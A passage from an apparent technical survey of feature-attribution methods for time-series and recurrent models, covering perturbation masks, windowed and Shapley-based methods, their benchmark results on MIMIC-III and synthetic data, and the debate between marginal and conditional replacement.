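On the Spike data, FIT had an AUPRC of 0.87, slightly below both kinds of occlusion. On the "State" data, where a hidden state switches between two regimes and determines which variable sets the label, FIT scored 0.17 and no other method scored above 0.04. But the test counted only the relevant variable at the moment of a switch as correct, which suits a method that measures shifts. Crabbé and van der Schaar point out that one variable determines the label at every step. When they counted all of these entries as correct, integrated gradients scored 0.79 and FIT scored at most 0.70.

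Tonekaboni and colleagues also used MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records from a Boston hospital. They removed the 50 readings that each method scored highest for each patient and measured the fall in AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a patient who died above one who survived. AUROC fell by 0.133 for FIT, 0.095 for occlusion with noise and 0.056 for integrated gradients. They included only patients whose predicted risk changed by more than 0.85, which again favors FIT. On a second task, predicting treatments such as ventilation, AUROC fell less for FIT (0.050) than for integrated gradients (0.068).

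### WinIT: counting delayed effects

FIT measures a reading's effect only on the prediction at the same step. If a fever raises the predicted risk two hours later, FIT does not attribute that increase to the fever. Leung and colleagues' method, Windowed Feature Importance in Time (WinIT), also measures a reading's effect on later predictions.

To find the effect of a reading at step a on the prediction at step b, it isn't enough to remove that one reading, because later readings of the same variable may reveal what it was. WinIT therefore removes the variable from a through b, then from a+1 through b, and takes the difference:

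I(S, a, b) = i(S, a…b) − i(S, a+1…b)

Here i is the sum of the absolute changes in the predicted probabilities at step b. When a equals b, there is nothing to subtract. If a spike at step 3 changes the prediction at step 5, removing steps 3 to 5 has a large effect and removing steps 4 to 5 has almost none, so step 3 gets a high score. Step 2 gets a score near zero because removing steps 2 to 5 has about the same effect as removing steps 3 to 5. For a single prediction, a variable's scores within the window add up to the effect of removing that variable from the whole window. A reading's final score is the average of its effects over up to N predictions.

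WinIT replaces the removed stretch with values drawn from a generative model that uses only readings from before the stretch begins. The replacement values may therefore not fit what the other variables did during that stretch.

Leung and colleagues delayed the label in the Spike data by two steps. WinIT had an AUPRC of 0.996, compared with 0.883 for the best gradient-based method. Both kinds of occlusion fell to 0.005 and FIT to 0.002. WinIT needs a window that covers the delay, and here its score levelled off once the window size N reached 3.

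On MIMIC-III, removing the top 50 readings lowered the area under the curve by 0.099 for WinIT, 0.073 for FIT and 0.020 for integrated gradients. The test replaced each removed reading, and all later readings of that variable, with the value just before the removed reading. This erases more data when the chosen reading is early, so it penalises methods that choose late ones, as integrated gradients do. Leung and colleagues then stopped the replacement once the variable had moved by more than one standard deviation. WinIT still ranked first, but the order of the gradient methods and the other removal methods changed.

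### Learned masks

Crabbé and van der Schaar's Dynamask searches for a small set of entries that is enough to preserve the prediction, instead of scoring each entry separately. It gives each entry a mask value m(t,i) between 0 and 1, where 1 leaves the entry unchanged and 0 replaces it completely. The mask values are the attribution map.

Dynamask builds the replacement from the same variable at neighbouring times. One option fades the entry towards a moving average μ(t,i):

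m(t,i) × x(t,i) + (1 − m(t,i)) × μ(t,i)

Another averages only past values, for cases where the future is unknown. The third applies a Gaussian blur that widens as the mask value falls.

Gradient descent then finds the mask M that minimises a sum of three terms, where two weights, λ_a and λ_c, set the balance:

error + λ_a × ‖sort(M) − r_a‖² + λ_c × Σ |m(t+1,i) − m(t,i)|

The error is the difference between the predictions for the original and perturbed sequences. The next term, the area constraint, pushes the mask to keep a chosen fraction a of the entries. It sorts the mask values and compares them with a vector r_a of zeros followed by ones. With ten entries and a = 0.3, r_a has seven zeros and three ones. The last term discourages abrupt changes in the mask over time. Crabbé and van der Schaar repeat the search for different values of a and keep the smallest a whose error stays below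 a threshold.

A set of inputs can preserve the output without containing the inputs with the largest effects. In the linear network, the output of 0.5 is the sum of four contributions: 1 from u(1), 0.5 from u(2), 1 from v(2) and −2 from v(3). If zeros replace the removed entries, keeping only u(2) reproduces the output, because the other three contributions cancel. The ideal mask therefore gives a score of 1 to u(2), the smallest contributor, and a score of 0 to v(3), the largest in magnitude.

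On the State data, where one third of the entries matter, Dynamask scored 32% of entries above 0.5, while integrated gradients scored 87% above 0.5. Dynamask's AUPRC was 0.85, against 0.79 for integrated gradients. In a simpler test, where the model was a known formula that used only a few of the inputs, Crabbé and van der Schaar report an "area under the recall curve" of 0.58 to 0.68 for Dynamask and 0.14 to 0.16 for the other methods. This gap greatly overstates Dynamask's advantage, because the measure equals the average score of the truly important inputs on a scale from 0 to 1 and so rewards scores close to 1. All the methods had a precision of at least 0.99, so they separated the important inputs from the rest almost perfectly.

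Nearly binary scores also produce many ties. Leung and colleagues found that Dynamask's AUPRC on their version of the State data was 0.278 when they interpolated between tied scores, as Crabbé and van der Schaar had done, and 0.038 when they did not.

### Learning the replacement as well

Dynamask's replacements are fixed and local. Enguehard (2023), in *Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions*, gives the example of a series with regular spikes. One of the regular spikes is probably unimportant, but blurring it breaks the pattern and may change the prediction. A better replacement would be another spike. Enguehard's method, ExtrMask, therefore trains a small recurrent network NN to produce the replacement:

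m ⊙ x + (1 − m) ⊙ NN(x)

It minimises the prediction error plus penalties on the mask values and the size of NN(x). Without the penalty on NN(x), the network could copy the input, and an empty mask would then preserve the prediction perfectly without identifying which inputs matter. The penalty pulls the replacement towards zero, so the network fills in a missing spike only if leaving it out would change the prediction enough to outweigh the penalty.

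On data like the State data, integrated gradients had a precision of 0.92, ExtrMask 0.89 and Dynamask 0.71. Crabbé and van der Schaar had reported 0.88 for Dynamask and 0.56 for integrated gradients. Enguehard attributes the differences to problems in Dynamask's original code.

On MIMIC-III, Enguehard set the 20% of entries with the highest scores to zero. With ExtrMask's scores, 94.3% of predictions stayed the same, compared with 97.5% for Dynamask and 97.2% for integrated gradients (lower is better). A version of ExtrMask that always used zero as the replacement reached 95.1%, so three quarters of the improvement over Dynamask came without learning the replacement. Enguehard attributes Dynamask's weaker result to its replacements, which come from the same patient and reveal a lot about the removed values when a measurement changes little over time.

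The results also depend on the balance between the penalties. In the synthetic test, increasing the weight on the mask tenfold lowered the precision from 0.89 to 0.30. Real data has no correct answer to tune this weight against.

Enguehard also masked whole periods. Masking the last 12 hours changed every prediction of death to survival, while masking early hours had little effect. Integrated gradients tends to assign more importance to late readings, which Leung and colleagues think is probably due to vanishing gradients. Enguehard's result suggests that this emphasis may be at least partly correct, although the two papers explain different networks.

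Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Time Series via Contrastive and Locally Sparse Perturbations*, criticise the earlier replacements because zeros and means can lie outside the range of the data, while blurred and learned replacements can stay so close to the original that they still reveal the class. Their method, ContraLSP, trains the replacement to resemble sequences unlike the original more than sequences similar to it, so that it should be realistic but contain no evidence for the original prediction. ContraLSP also adds random noise to the mask during training to push its values towards 0 or 1, and learns how to smooth the mask over time.

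On the State data, ContraLSP's precision was 0.90 and ExtrMask's was 0.87. ContraLSP's precision fell to 0.88 without the contrastive training and to 0.77 without the learned smoothing, so most of the benefit came from the shape of the mask rather than from the new replacement. On MIMIC-III, setting the top 20% of entries to zero left 92.8% of predictions unchanged for ContraLSP and 94.3% for ExtrMask, but ContraLSP's results varied by about 2 points between runs.

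*TimeX++* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) addresses a fault in TimeX, a 2023 method that trains a copy of the model to handle masked sequences. Training the copy requires access to the model's weights, and the copy may not work like the original. If the masked sequence has very large values for one class and small ones for the other, the copy can also learn to predict the class from the size of the values, although they explain nothing about the original model.

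TimeX++ uses the original model and changes the sequence instead:

1. A network gives each entry a probability of being kept, and a random draw turns these probabilities into a mask.
2. Gaussian noise with the mean and variance of the data fills the gaps.
3. Another network rewrites the result so that it resembles the real data but stays close to the noisy version.
4. The original model classifies the rewritten sequence, and training rewards the two networks if its prediction stays the same.

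The training also limits the number of kept entries and favours connected stretches. Since the rewriting network produces the whole sequence, it could add evidence for the class that isn't in the kept entries. Keeping the result close to the noisy version limits this but doesn't rule it out. *TimeX++* reports better results than earlier methods on eight datasets. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026) extends the method to counterfactual explanations, which show what change to a sequence would alter the prediction.

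### The methods on equal terms

*Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers* (2026) describes masking methods as the dominant way to explain time-series models. Their lead depends heavily on the test. *TIMING* reran 13 existing methods on the same GRU and MIMIC-III task, replacing removed entries with zeros. The middle column of the table gives the share of predictions that stayed the same after the top 20% of entries were removed at once (lower is better). The last column gives the total movement as the top 50 were removed one by one, the measure from the section on gradients (higher is better).

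| Method | Predictions unchanged | Cumulative movement |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, uniform noise | 99.1% | 0.016 |
| Occlusion, training values | 97.5% | 0.120 |
| FIT | 99.1% | 0.015 |
| WinIT | 98.9% | 0.020 |
| Dynamask | 97.4% | 0.052 |
| ExtrMask | 93.2% | 0.204 |
| ContraLSP | 92.1% | 0.013 |
| TimeX++ | 98.7% | 0.027 |
| Integrated gradients | 97.4% | 0.342 |

ContraLSP is the best method on one measure and the worst on the other. *TIMING* attributes this to the signs of the effects. When many entries are removed at once, the effects of those that raised the prediction and those that lowered it cancel, so a method scores well if the entries it selects all push the prediction in the same direction. The paper tested this by ranking entries by their signed integrated gradients instead of the absolute values. With 10% of the entries removed, the share of unchanged predictions fell from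 97.4% to 85.5%, compared with 93.0% for ExtrMask. Changing the sort order was therefore enough for integrated gradients, an older method, to beat the learned masks on the test used to evaluate them.

The cumulative measure is also biased towards methods that score entries by their individual effects, as integrated gradients do, because it counts every change in the prediction, even if the next change reverses it. A mask is instead meant to preserve the prediction with few entries. Still, integrated gradients beat ExtrMask, ContraLSP and TimeX++ on this measure on all six real datasets, whether removed entries were replaced with zeros or averages.

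The choice of replacement also contributed to the poor results of FIT and WinIT. Both methods did well on MIMIC-III when the test carried the previous value forward, but did badly here, where the test replaced single entries with zeros.

### Finding the window and testing the order

The methods above explain single predictions. Sood and Craven (2021), in *Feature Importance Explanations for Temporal Black-Box Models*, use permutation to find out when a variable matters to a model as a whole, and whether the order of its values matters. As in ordinary permutation importance, the score is the increase in the model's loss. Their method, TIME, works as follows:

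1. Replace a variable's whole series with the series from another sequence, repeat this across the dataset, and record the average increase in loss.
2. If the increase is statistically significant, search for the longest stretch at the start of the series that accounts for less than a small share of it. Do the same at the end. What remains in between is the important window.
3. Test the window by exchanging only its values between sequences.
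4. If the window is significant, shuffle its values over time within each sequence. If this increases the loss, their order matters.

A parameter γ sets the share in step 2 of the procedure to (1 − γ)/2. If the linear network has independent inputs of equal variance and predicts its target perfectly, u(3) accounts for 76% of the effect of permuting u, u(2) for 19% and u(1) for 4.8%. With γ = 0.9, the time steps left out at each end of the window may account for up to 5% of the effect, so TIME would leave out u(1) and report time steps 2 and 3 as the window.

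The order test would be positive here because u(2) and u(3) have different weights. Sood and Craven suggest that a network whose predictions depend on order may be picking up trends, but a positive result can also come from a network that, like this linear one, only gives more weight to recent values.

To compute a p-value, they count how many permutations give a loss no higher than the original, add 1, and divide by the number of permutations plus 1. With 50 permutations, the smallest possible p-value is 1/51, or about 0.02. Because they run many tests, they also control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among all findings, at 10%.

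On 100 synthetic classifiers with 10 variables and 20 time steps, TIME found 92% of the relevant entries, and 5% of the entries it reported were wrong. Permuting each entry separately, with the same limit on false discoveries, found only 31%. Permuting a whole window at once makes weak effects much easier to detect. However, the synthetic models suited TIME because each relevant variable mattered in exactly one continuous window, as the method assumes. TIME also requires sequences of equal length with regular, aligned time steps. When a series is correlated over time, exchanging part of it breaks that part's connection with the rest and can inflate the score.

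Sood and Craven then analysed an LSTM that predicts deaths in MIMIC-III from 76 variables over 48 hours. Using TIME, they found 31 of the variables important, almost always in the later hours, which agrees with Enguehard's result. For some, the order of the values also mattered. When they retrained the LSTM on only these variables and windows, its area under the curve was 0.836, compared with 0.838 for the original and an average of 0.801 for random selections of the same size. The selected data therefore contain nearly all the information needed for the task. But the retrained LSTM is a new network, so we can't conclude from its accuracy that the original relied on the same inputs.

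## How are Shapley values computed when the inputs form a sequence?

Removing inputs one at a time fails when two of them carry the same information. Suppose a network outputs 1 if at least one of two readings is high and 0 otherwise, and both readings are currently high. Replacing either one with a normal value leaves the output at 1, so each scores 0, even though replacing both would change the output to 0. The Shapley value gives each reading a score of one half.

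The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. In attribution, the inputs are the players. The value v(S) of a subset S is the network's output when the inputs in S keep their values and replacements stand in for the rest. With n inputs, the score of input i is

φ(i) = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

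where the sum runs over all subsets S that do not contain i. The last bracket is the effect of adding i to S. The fraction in front of it is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the members of S come before i, so the score is the average effect of adding i in a random order. With the two readings, whichever comes first changes the output by 1 and the other changes nothing. Each comes first in half of the orders.

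Shapley proved that only this division satisfies the following four axioms. The first is completeness, which is called efficiency in this setting. Two inputs that have the same effect on the output when added to any subset of the others get the same score (symmetry), and an input that never changes the output gets zero (null player). If the output is the sum of two functions, each input's score is the sum of its scores for the two functions (additivity).

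The axioms don't specify what counts as a player. In the earlier example of a stored value multiplied by 50 gates, the stored value gets 1/51 of the output if every factor is a player, the same share it gets from integrated gradients. If one variable sets all the gates and its whole history is a single player, the stored value gets one half. The analyst must also choose what replaces removed inputs. *MotionBench-XAI* (2026), a benchmark for models of motion data, varies the players and the replacement independently.

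### Too many subsets

A day of hourly readings of 14 variables has 336 entries, and 336 players form 2^336 subsets, a number with 102 digits.

There is probably no efficient way to compute Shapley values for recurrent networks in general. In *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025) consider recurrent classifiers with ReLU units that read sequences of symbols. They prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether an input's Shapley value is above zero, even with one fixed baseline. Their proof uses a network that treats each input as a voter, adds up the weighted votes and compares the total with a quota. An input's Shapley value is then positive exactly if its vote can ever change the result, and deciding whether it can is known to be hard.

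The nonlinear units cause the difficulty. A weighted automaton also reads symbols one by one, but it only multiplies its state by a matrix that depends on the current symbol. Marzouk and colleagues compute exact Shapley values for this model in polynomial time, with either a fixed baseline or marginal replacement. A single Mamba-type update has this form if its inputs come from a finite set of symbols, but a full Mamba model has nonlinear functions between its layers. Conditional replacement is harder. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations under Markovian Distributions* (2024) gives a polynomial-time method for weighted automata when each symbol depends only on the one before it, but the problem becomes intractable if the symbols depend on hidden states instead.

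In practice, researchers estimate the scores from a sample of subsets. The most common tool is KernelSHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017. It runs the model on many random subsets and fits a linear function to the outputs, with one coefficient per player. The regression weights the subsets so that the coefficients would equal the Shapley values if the sample included every subset.

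### Pruning old events

*TimeSHAP* (Bento, Saleiro and colleagues, 2021) perturbs the whole input sequence and replaces the removed values with training averages. Some users of KernelSHAP had perturbed only the latest input vector of a recurrent network and left the hidden state unchanged, so earlier inputs got no credit. The players in TimeSHAP can be variables with their whole history, events (time steps) with all their variables, or single entries (one variable at one time step).

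To limit the number of players, TimeSHAP merges old events that hardly matter:

1. Split the sequence just before the latest event, and treat the older and the newer part as two players.
2. Run the network on all four combinations and compute the exact Shapley value of the older part.
3. If its absolute value is below a tolerance, merge the older part into a single player. Otherwise, move the split back by one event and repeat.

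This takes only a few runs per event, but opposite effects can cancel. If one old event raised the output by 0.3 and another lowered it by 0.3, the method would merge them and attribute no effect to either.

To score single entries, TimeSHAP first finds the most important events and variables, then separately scores only the entries where they intersect. Bento and colleagues illustrate this with 60 events and 10 variables, where selecting two important events and three important variables reduces the 600 entries to 13 players, made up of six single entries and seven groups of entries.

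Bento and colleagues applied the method to a GRU that detects when a fraudster has taken over a bank account. Its inputs are logins, transactions and changes to account settings. In 1,000 sequences that the network had flagged, pruning reduced the median length from 138.5 events to 14, about 10% of the original. The mean fell less sharply, from 182 to 33, and one sequence still had 1,130 events. The scores also became more stable, but they still varied considerably. Over ten repeated runs, their standard deviation fell from 1.71 to 0.98 times their mean.

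On average, the latest event accounted for 41% of the score and earlier events for 59%, so the output depended heavily on the network's memory. Bento and colleagues explained the first alarm in each sequence, which the latest event often helps to trigger, so that event's share is probably smaller in later alarms. In one flagged sequence of 286 events, the latest transaction contributed only 0.001 to a score of 0.84. Four events earlier, someone had changed the account settings, and a login and further transactions followed. Fraud analysts know this pattern well, and the network had evidently detected it before the latest transaction.

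The client's age also had a high score, which made Bento and colleagues suspect that the network treated older clients unfairly. A later audit found that the network raised more false alarms for older clients. The score alone could not have shown this, because older people are also more often victims of fraud, and a network can use age without making more errors for one group.

Two variables had a score of zero in every sequence. Each had the same value throughout the data, so replacing it with its average changed nothing.

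### Windows and segments

Critics of TimeSHAP object that the oldest inputs are not always the least important. *WindowSHAP* (Nayebi, Tipirneni and colleagues, 2023) instead divides each variable's history into windows and treats each window as a player. The windows can have a fixed length, slide along the sequence, or adapt to it. The adaptive version starts with one window per variable and splits in half any window whose score exceeds a threshold.

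Nayebi and colleagues tested the method on three recurrent networks for clinical data. With 62 variables and 120 hourly steps, merging every ten steps into one window reduced the number of players from 7,440 to 744 and cut computing time by 80%. They also altered the highest-scored inputs and measured how much the network's loss grew. The window method did about as well as KernelSHAP and TimeSHAP or better, though KernelSHAP was slightly ahead in one test.

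They see it as an advantage that opposite scores within a window cancel. This makes sense for a network that responds to the change between two readings, since the window's score is then the effect of that change. But if a dangerous spike raises the predicted risk and the recovery lowers it, a window containing both may score near zero, and the adaptive version would never split it.

The exact placement of the windows seems to matter little. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (Papadeas, Serramazza and colleagues, 2025) compared eight ways of dividing a series into segments, using five datasets. The number of segments mattered more than the method, and equal-length segments usually did at least as well as those from algorithms that search for natural breaks. However, none of the four classifiers was recurrent.

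They also found that a segment's score should be divided by its length before ranking single time steps. For example, a segment of 50 steps with a score of 1 has 0.02 per step, while a segment of 5 steps with a score of 0.5 has 0.1. If every step instead gets its segment's full score, the steps in the long segment rank first and the scores no longer add up to the output.

Other methods group across variables as well. In *GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026), a player is a group of related variables over a stretch of time. *GRAIL* (2026) uses Owen values, a version of Shapley values for players in nested groups, which in this case are variables and their time regions. It also trains a network to predict the scores, so it doesn't have to sample again for every sequence. *ShaTS* (2025) measures how much time grouping saves in a system that detects faults in industrial sensors. Scoring every entry and then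 adding up the scores by sensor made the time per explanation rise steeply with the length of the window. Grouping the entries by sensor from the start avoided most of this increase.

Adding up the scores of individual entries can also give a different result from grouping the entries first. If an output is 1 only when three entries are all present, each entry gets one third. The scores of two entries from the same variable then add up to two thirds, but that variable would get only one half if its history were a single player.

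### Formulas for linear models

A linear model's Shapley values can be computed without sampling, because adding an entry changes the output by the same amount whichever subset it joins. The entry's Shapley value is therefore its coefficient times its difference from the baseline, as in the first section's linear example. Villani, Lockhart and Magazzeni (2022), in *Feature Importance for Time Series Data*, derive such formulas for VARMAX models, a standard family of linear forecasting models that predict several variables from their past values, outside inputs and the model's own past forecast errors.

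The past errors are the difficult part, because they are not inputs. Villani and colleagues replace each error with the difference between two successive values, which is correct only if the model always forecasts no change. In general, the errors follow a recurrence. Suppose that the forecast is half of the last error, and each error e(t) is the difference between the actual value y(t) and its forecast:

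e(t) = y(t) − 0.5 e(t−1)

Unrolling this recurrence gives coefficients of 0.5, −0.25, 0.125 and so on for the past values. The substitution by Villani and colleagues gives 0.5 and −0.5, then zero for all older values. The Shapley values are still coefficients times differences, but the coefficients have to come from the unrolled recurrence.

### Time-consistent values

Villani and colleagues also borrow an idea from agreements that run over many years. To keep partners from leaving early, game theorists pay out each partner's share in instalments. In a sequence, a variable's total score takes the place of the share:

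1. Compute the Shapley value φ(0, i) of each variable i, with its whole history as one player.
2. Fix all variables at their real values for the first t steps, and compute the Shapley value φ(t, i) of what remains of variable i.
3. Give the variable's next step the score β(t, i) = φ(t, i) − φ(t+1, i), the amount by which its remaining value falls once that step is fixed too.

A variable's scores across all steps add up to its total. With N variables and W steps, the method evaluates W × 2^N subsets instead of 2^(W × N). For 14 variables and 24 steps, it evaluates 393,216 subsets.

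Time-consistent scores need less computation because the method averages over the orders of the variables but adds the time steps in only one order, from past to future. In the example of two high readings, if both belong to the same variable, the earlier reading gets the full score of 1 and the later one gets 0. If the output were 1 only when both readings were high, the later one would get the full score. A time-consistent score measures what a reading adds to the readings before it. That can be useful in live monitoring, but redundant readings no longer get equal scores.

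For an LSTM that predicts household electricity use from ten-step windows, time-consistent values differed sharply from entry-level Shapley values, with a wider range and larger spikes, especially at the oldest steps. One likely reason is that successive readings largely repeat each other, so the credit goes to the oldest one. Villani and colleagues did not test which values described the LSTM better.

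### Separating value from position

All these methods leave the inputs in their original order. *OrdShap* (Hill, Hill and colleagues, 2025) points out that a medical test may matter because of its result or because of when it took place, and that an ordinary Shapley value mixes the two. OrdShap moves each input to every position in the sequence, shuffles the others, and computes the input's Shapley value each time. The average of these values is the input's value importance. Its position importance is the slope of a line fitted to the values against position, which is positive if the input raises the output more when it comes later.

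OrdShap's toy example is a game in which a player draws items from a pile and loses everything drawn before the bag. With one hat and one bag, the hat is worth 3 if it is drawn after the bag and 0 otherwise. If the hat came first, the total is 0 and so are both Shapley values. OrdShap gives the hat a score of 0 in first place and 1.5 in second place, so its value importance is 0.75 and its position importance is 1.5. The bag has the same value importance but a position importance of −1.5, because it is worth more when drawn early.

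The value scores add up to 1.5, although the actual output was 0. They divide up the output averaged over all orders, so they do not explain the prediction for the order that occurred. Shuffling can also produce impossible histories, such as a treatment before the test that led to it, and the model's outputs for such histories may mean little.

Hill and colleagues tested OrdShap on transformers, not on recurrent networks. For one hospital patient, a bedside glucose test had a high KernelSHAP score for the length of the stay. OrdShap attributed most of that score to the test's position in the sequence, with a later test pointing to a longer stay. For movie reviews, the order of the sentences hardly mattered. Sood and Craven's permutation test, described in the previous section, can show that order matters to a model as a whole, while OrdShap shows which inputs in one sequence have an effect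 that depends on order.

### Explaining a forecast's error

Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues (2026), in *TempShap*, return to single entries as players, but they divide a different quantity. For every step of a forecast, the value of a subset is the negative squared error:

v(S) = −(actual value − forecast from the entries in S)²

An entry with a positive score made the forecast more accurate, and one with a negative score made it less accurate. To estimate the scores, TempShap starts with every entry at its training average, restores the entries one by one in a random order, and records how the error changes each time. It then repeats this in reverse order and averages the two results. One order takes 337 runs and scores all 336 entries. The scores add up exactly to the total reduction in error, however few orders the method samples.

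For example, suppose a forecast is 0 with both of two entries masked, restoring entry A adds 2, and restoring entry B adds 1. If the actual value is 3, the squared error is 9 with both masked, 1 with only A restored, 4 with only B restored, and 0 with both restored. Restoring A first reduces the error by 8, and then restoring B reduces it by 1. Restoring B first reduces the error by 5, and then restoring A reduces it by 4. The exact Shapley values are the averages over these two orders, 6 for A and 3 for B.

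If the forecaster is affine (linear plus a constant), averaging over one order and its reverse gives exact Shapley values for any number of entries. Restoring an entry shifts the forecast by a fixed amount, so the squared error contains only terms for single entries and for pairs. A pair's term goes to whichever entry is restored later. Reversing the order gives the term to the other entry, so each gets half on average, which matches the Shapley value.

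An LSTM also has interactions among three or more entries, so one pair of orders gives only an estimate of the Shapley values. For an LSTM that forecasts temperature from a day of weather data, the typical error of the scores was 22% with one pair and 4% with 32 pairs. Using the same number of orders without pairing them gave errors of 60% and 11%. Using 32 pairs takes 21,568 runs of the LSTM per sequence.

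These scores explain the forecast's error, not the forecast itself. If the actual value in the example had been 0 instead of 3, the scores would be −6 and −3, even though the forecast would be the same and A and B would still have added 2 and 1 to it. Computing the scores requires knowing the outcome, so they can't help a doctor or trader decide whether to trust a new prediction. They are better suited to finding which inputs improved or worsened past forecasts. The average timing of the scores depended much less on whether Zhao and colleagues divided the error or the forecast among the inputs. The average position of the important inputs differed by at most 0.3 time steps between the two.

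A test of redundancy used two noisy copies of the same signal. When the correlation between the copies was 0.98, the scores from removing entries one at a time added up to 50% of the loss in accuracy from removing both copies, and TempShap's scores added up to 104%. At a correlation of 0.2, the difference between the methods was too small to distinguish from noise. When the test was repeated with whole variables as players, the two copies' scores added up to 347% of their joint value, even though these Shapley values were computed exactly. Efficiency therefore does not guarantee that the scores of a redundant pair add up to the pair's joint value.

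The deletion results depend on how the test fills in removed entries. Zhao and colleagues ranked the entries by their average scores on one set of sequences and deleted them in that order on another, in 27 runs with LSTMs, transformers and linear models. When training averages replaced the deleted entries, forecasts worsened faster with TempShap's ranking than with one-at-a-time removal in 26 runs, and faster than with PAX-TS, a method based on local perturbations, in 24. When values predicted from the remaining entries replaced them, forecasts worsened faster with TempShap's ranking than with one-at-a-time removal in only 11 runs, and faster than with PAX-TS in only 3. TempShap also uses training averages to compute its scores, so the first test matches its assumptions.

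## Should an input get credit when it acts only through other inputs?

The choice between marginal and conditional replacement reflects a disagreement about what a score should describe. Suppose a patient's temperature at noon largely determines the temperature at 1 pm, and a network bases its output on the 1 pm reading alone. Changing the noon reading in the network's input would not affect the output, so the noon reading gets no credit with marginal replacement. It can get credit with conditional replacement, because it can be used to partly predict the 1 pm reading and therefore the output.

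In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) call marginal scores true to the model and conditional scores true to the data. They argue that the right choice depends on the application, but others defend one type of score in general.

### The case for marginal replacement

Like Shapley effects, conditional Shapley values can credit an input that the model doesn't use. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, give an example where the output is x1, and an unused input, x2, always equals x1. Both inputs are 0 or 1 with equal probability, so when both are 1, the output is 0.5 above its average. Conditional Shapley values then give each input 0.25, while marginal ones give 0.5 to x1 and nothing to x2.

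Their argument for the marginal result is causal. They distinguish a real property, such as a patient's temperature, from the number entered into the algorithm. One property may influence another, but changing one input number leaves the others as they are. To measure that number's effect on the output, one should therefore set it to its value and let the other inputs vary as they usually do, without adjusting them to fit. This is marginal replacement, which is why its Shapley values are also called interventional. Computing them requires no knowledge of causes in the world, since the only causal relation involved is between the algorithm's inputs and its output.

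KernelSHAP defines its scores with conditional replacement and approximates them with marginal replacement. Janzing and colleagues conclude that the scores should have been defined with marginal replacement, so estimating the conditional scores more accurately would make the attributions worse.

### The case for conditional replacement

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) object in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* that marginal replacement combines values from different cases into inputs that could never occur, for which the model's outputs may be meaningless. They want scores to depend only on the model's behaviour on the "data manifold", the set of inputs that can occur. Two models that agree on all of these inputs would then get the same explanation.

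They use outlier detection to demonstrate the problem. A normal case has 20 noisy readings, all close to 0 or all close to 1. In an outlier, the first five readings are close to one of these values and the rest are close to the other, so the first five should get the highest scores. Marginal Shapley values failed this test for a quarter of the outliers at the lowest noise level and two thirds at the highest, while conditional values failed much less often. Marginal replacement mixes readings near 0 with readings near 1, so the calculation compares the real outlier with outliers it has created.

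In another experiment, Frye and colleagues trained a network to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000, then trained it further to stop responding to changes in the recorded sex. The new network made the same predictions for 98.5% of people, but its marginal score for sex fell to zero. The conditional scores of the two networks were similar. The zero is correct as a measure of whether the network uses the recorded sex, but Frye and colleagues see it as hiding a bias that is still there. The conditional score is more useful to an auditor looking for indirect discrimination, who needs to know whether the predictions still differ by sex.

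A stronger objection is that marginal scores can be wrong about the model too. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) describes earlier experiments with models that relied entirely on a sensitive attribute, such as race, on realistic inputs. The experimenters changed the models' behavior only on unrealistic inputs, and the marginal Shapley values then gave the attribute no credit.

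### Loans and genes

Chen and colleagues illustrate their position with two applications. In the first, loan applicants want to know what to change to improve their chances. The researchers trained a logistic regression to predict default and ranked each applicant's features by their Shapley values. They then replaced up to ten features with their averages, one after another. The predicted risk fell much faster when the ranking used marginal Shapley values.

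This result follows almost directly from the definition, because in a linear model a feature's marginal Shapley value equals the amount the model's score changes when the applicant sets that feature to its mean. The test also assumes that applicants can change one feature without affecting the others. Someone who takes a better-paid job may also move house and open new accounts, and marginal Shapley values leave out these effects.

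In the second application, biologists want to know which genes determine the response to a drug. Chen and colleagues took real activity data for 1,000 genes in leukemia patients and simulated a response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a Lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Conditional Shapley values found more of the 40 genes than marginal ones because they also give credit to the dropped genes. But marginal values found more genes with an elastic net, which spreads its weights over correlated inputs, than they had with the Lasso. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours.

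### Three models that test the difference

*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) argues that most attribution methods cannot separate direct from indirect influence when a series is correlated over time. It uses three forecasting models with two inputs, x(1) and x(2):

- f₁ = b x(2)
- f₂ = b x(2) + g x(1)
- f₃ = b x(2) + g (x(2) − d x(1))

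For f₁ and f₂, the data follow x(2) = d x(1) + noise. For f₃, they follow x(2) = d x(1) without noise, so the bracket in f₃ is always zero and f₃ gives the same forecasts as f₁ on all data that can occur.

The paper sets two conditions for a good score. The first, on-manifold evaluation, requires that models get the same scores if they agree on all inputs that can occur. The second, conditional separation, requires that an input get zero if it adds no information about the forecast once all the other inputs are known. Under these conditions, x(1) should get zero for f₁ and f₃ and a non-zero score for f₂.

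The conditions are part of a broader criterion called DAG-faithfulness. A directed acyclic graph (DAG) is a set of nodes joined by arrows that never form a loop. Here an arrow runs from an input to a forecast if the forecast still depends on that input when everything else is known. An explanation is DAG-faithful if the graph drawn from its scores implies the same conditional independencies as the model's graph.

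The table shows the average size of the score for x(1):

| Method | f₁ (should be 0) | f₂ (should not be 0) | f₃ (should be 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| TimeSHAP | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| ShapTime | 1.27 | 1.60 | 1.80 |
| Plain gradient | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Dynamask | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| FIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
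| WinIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

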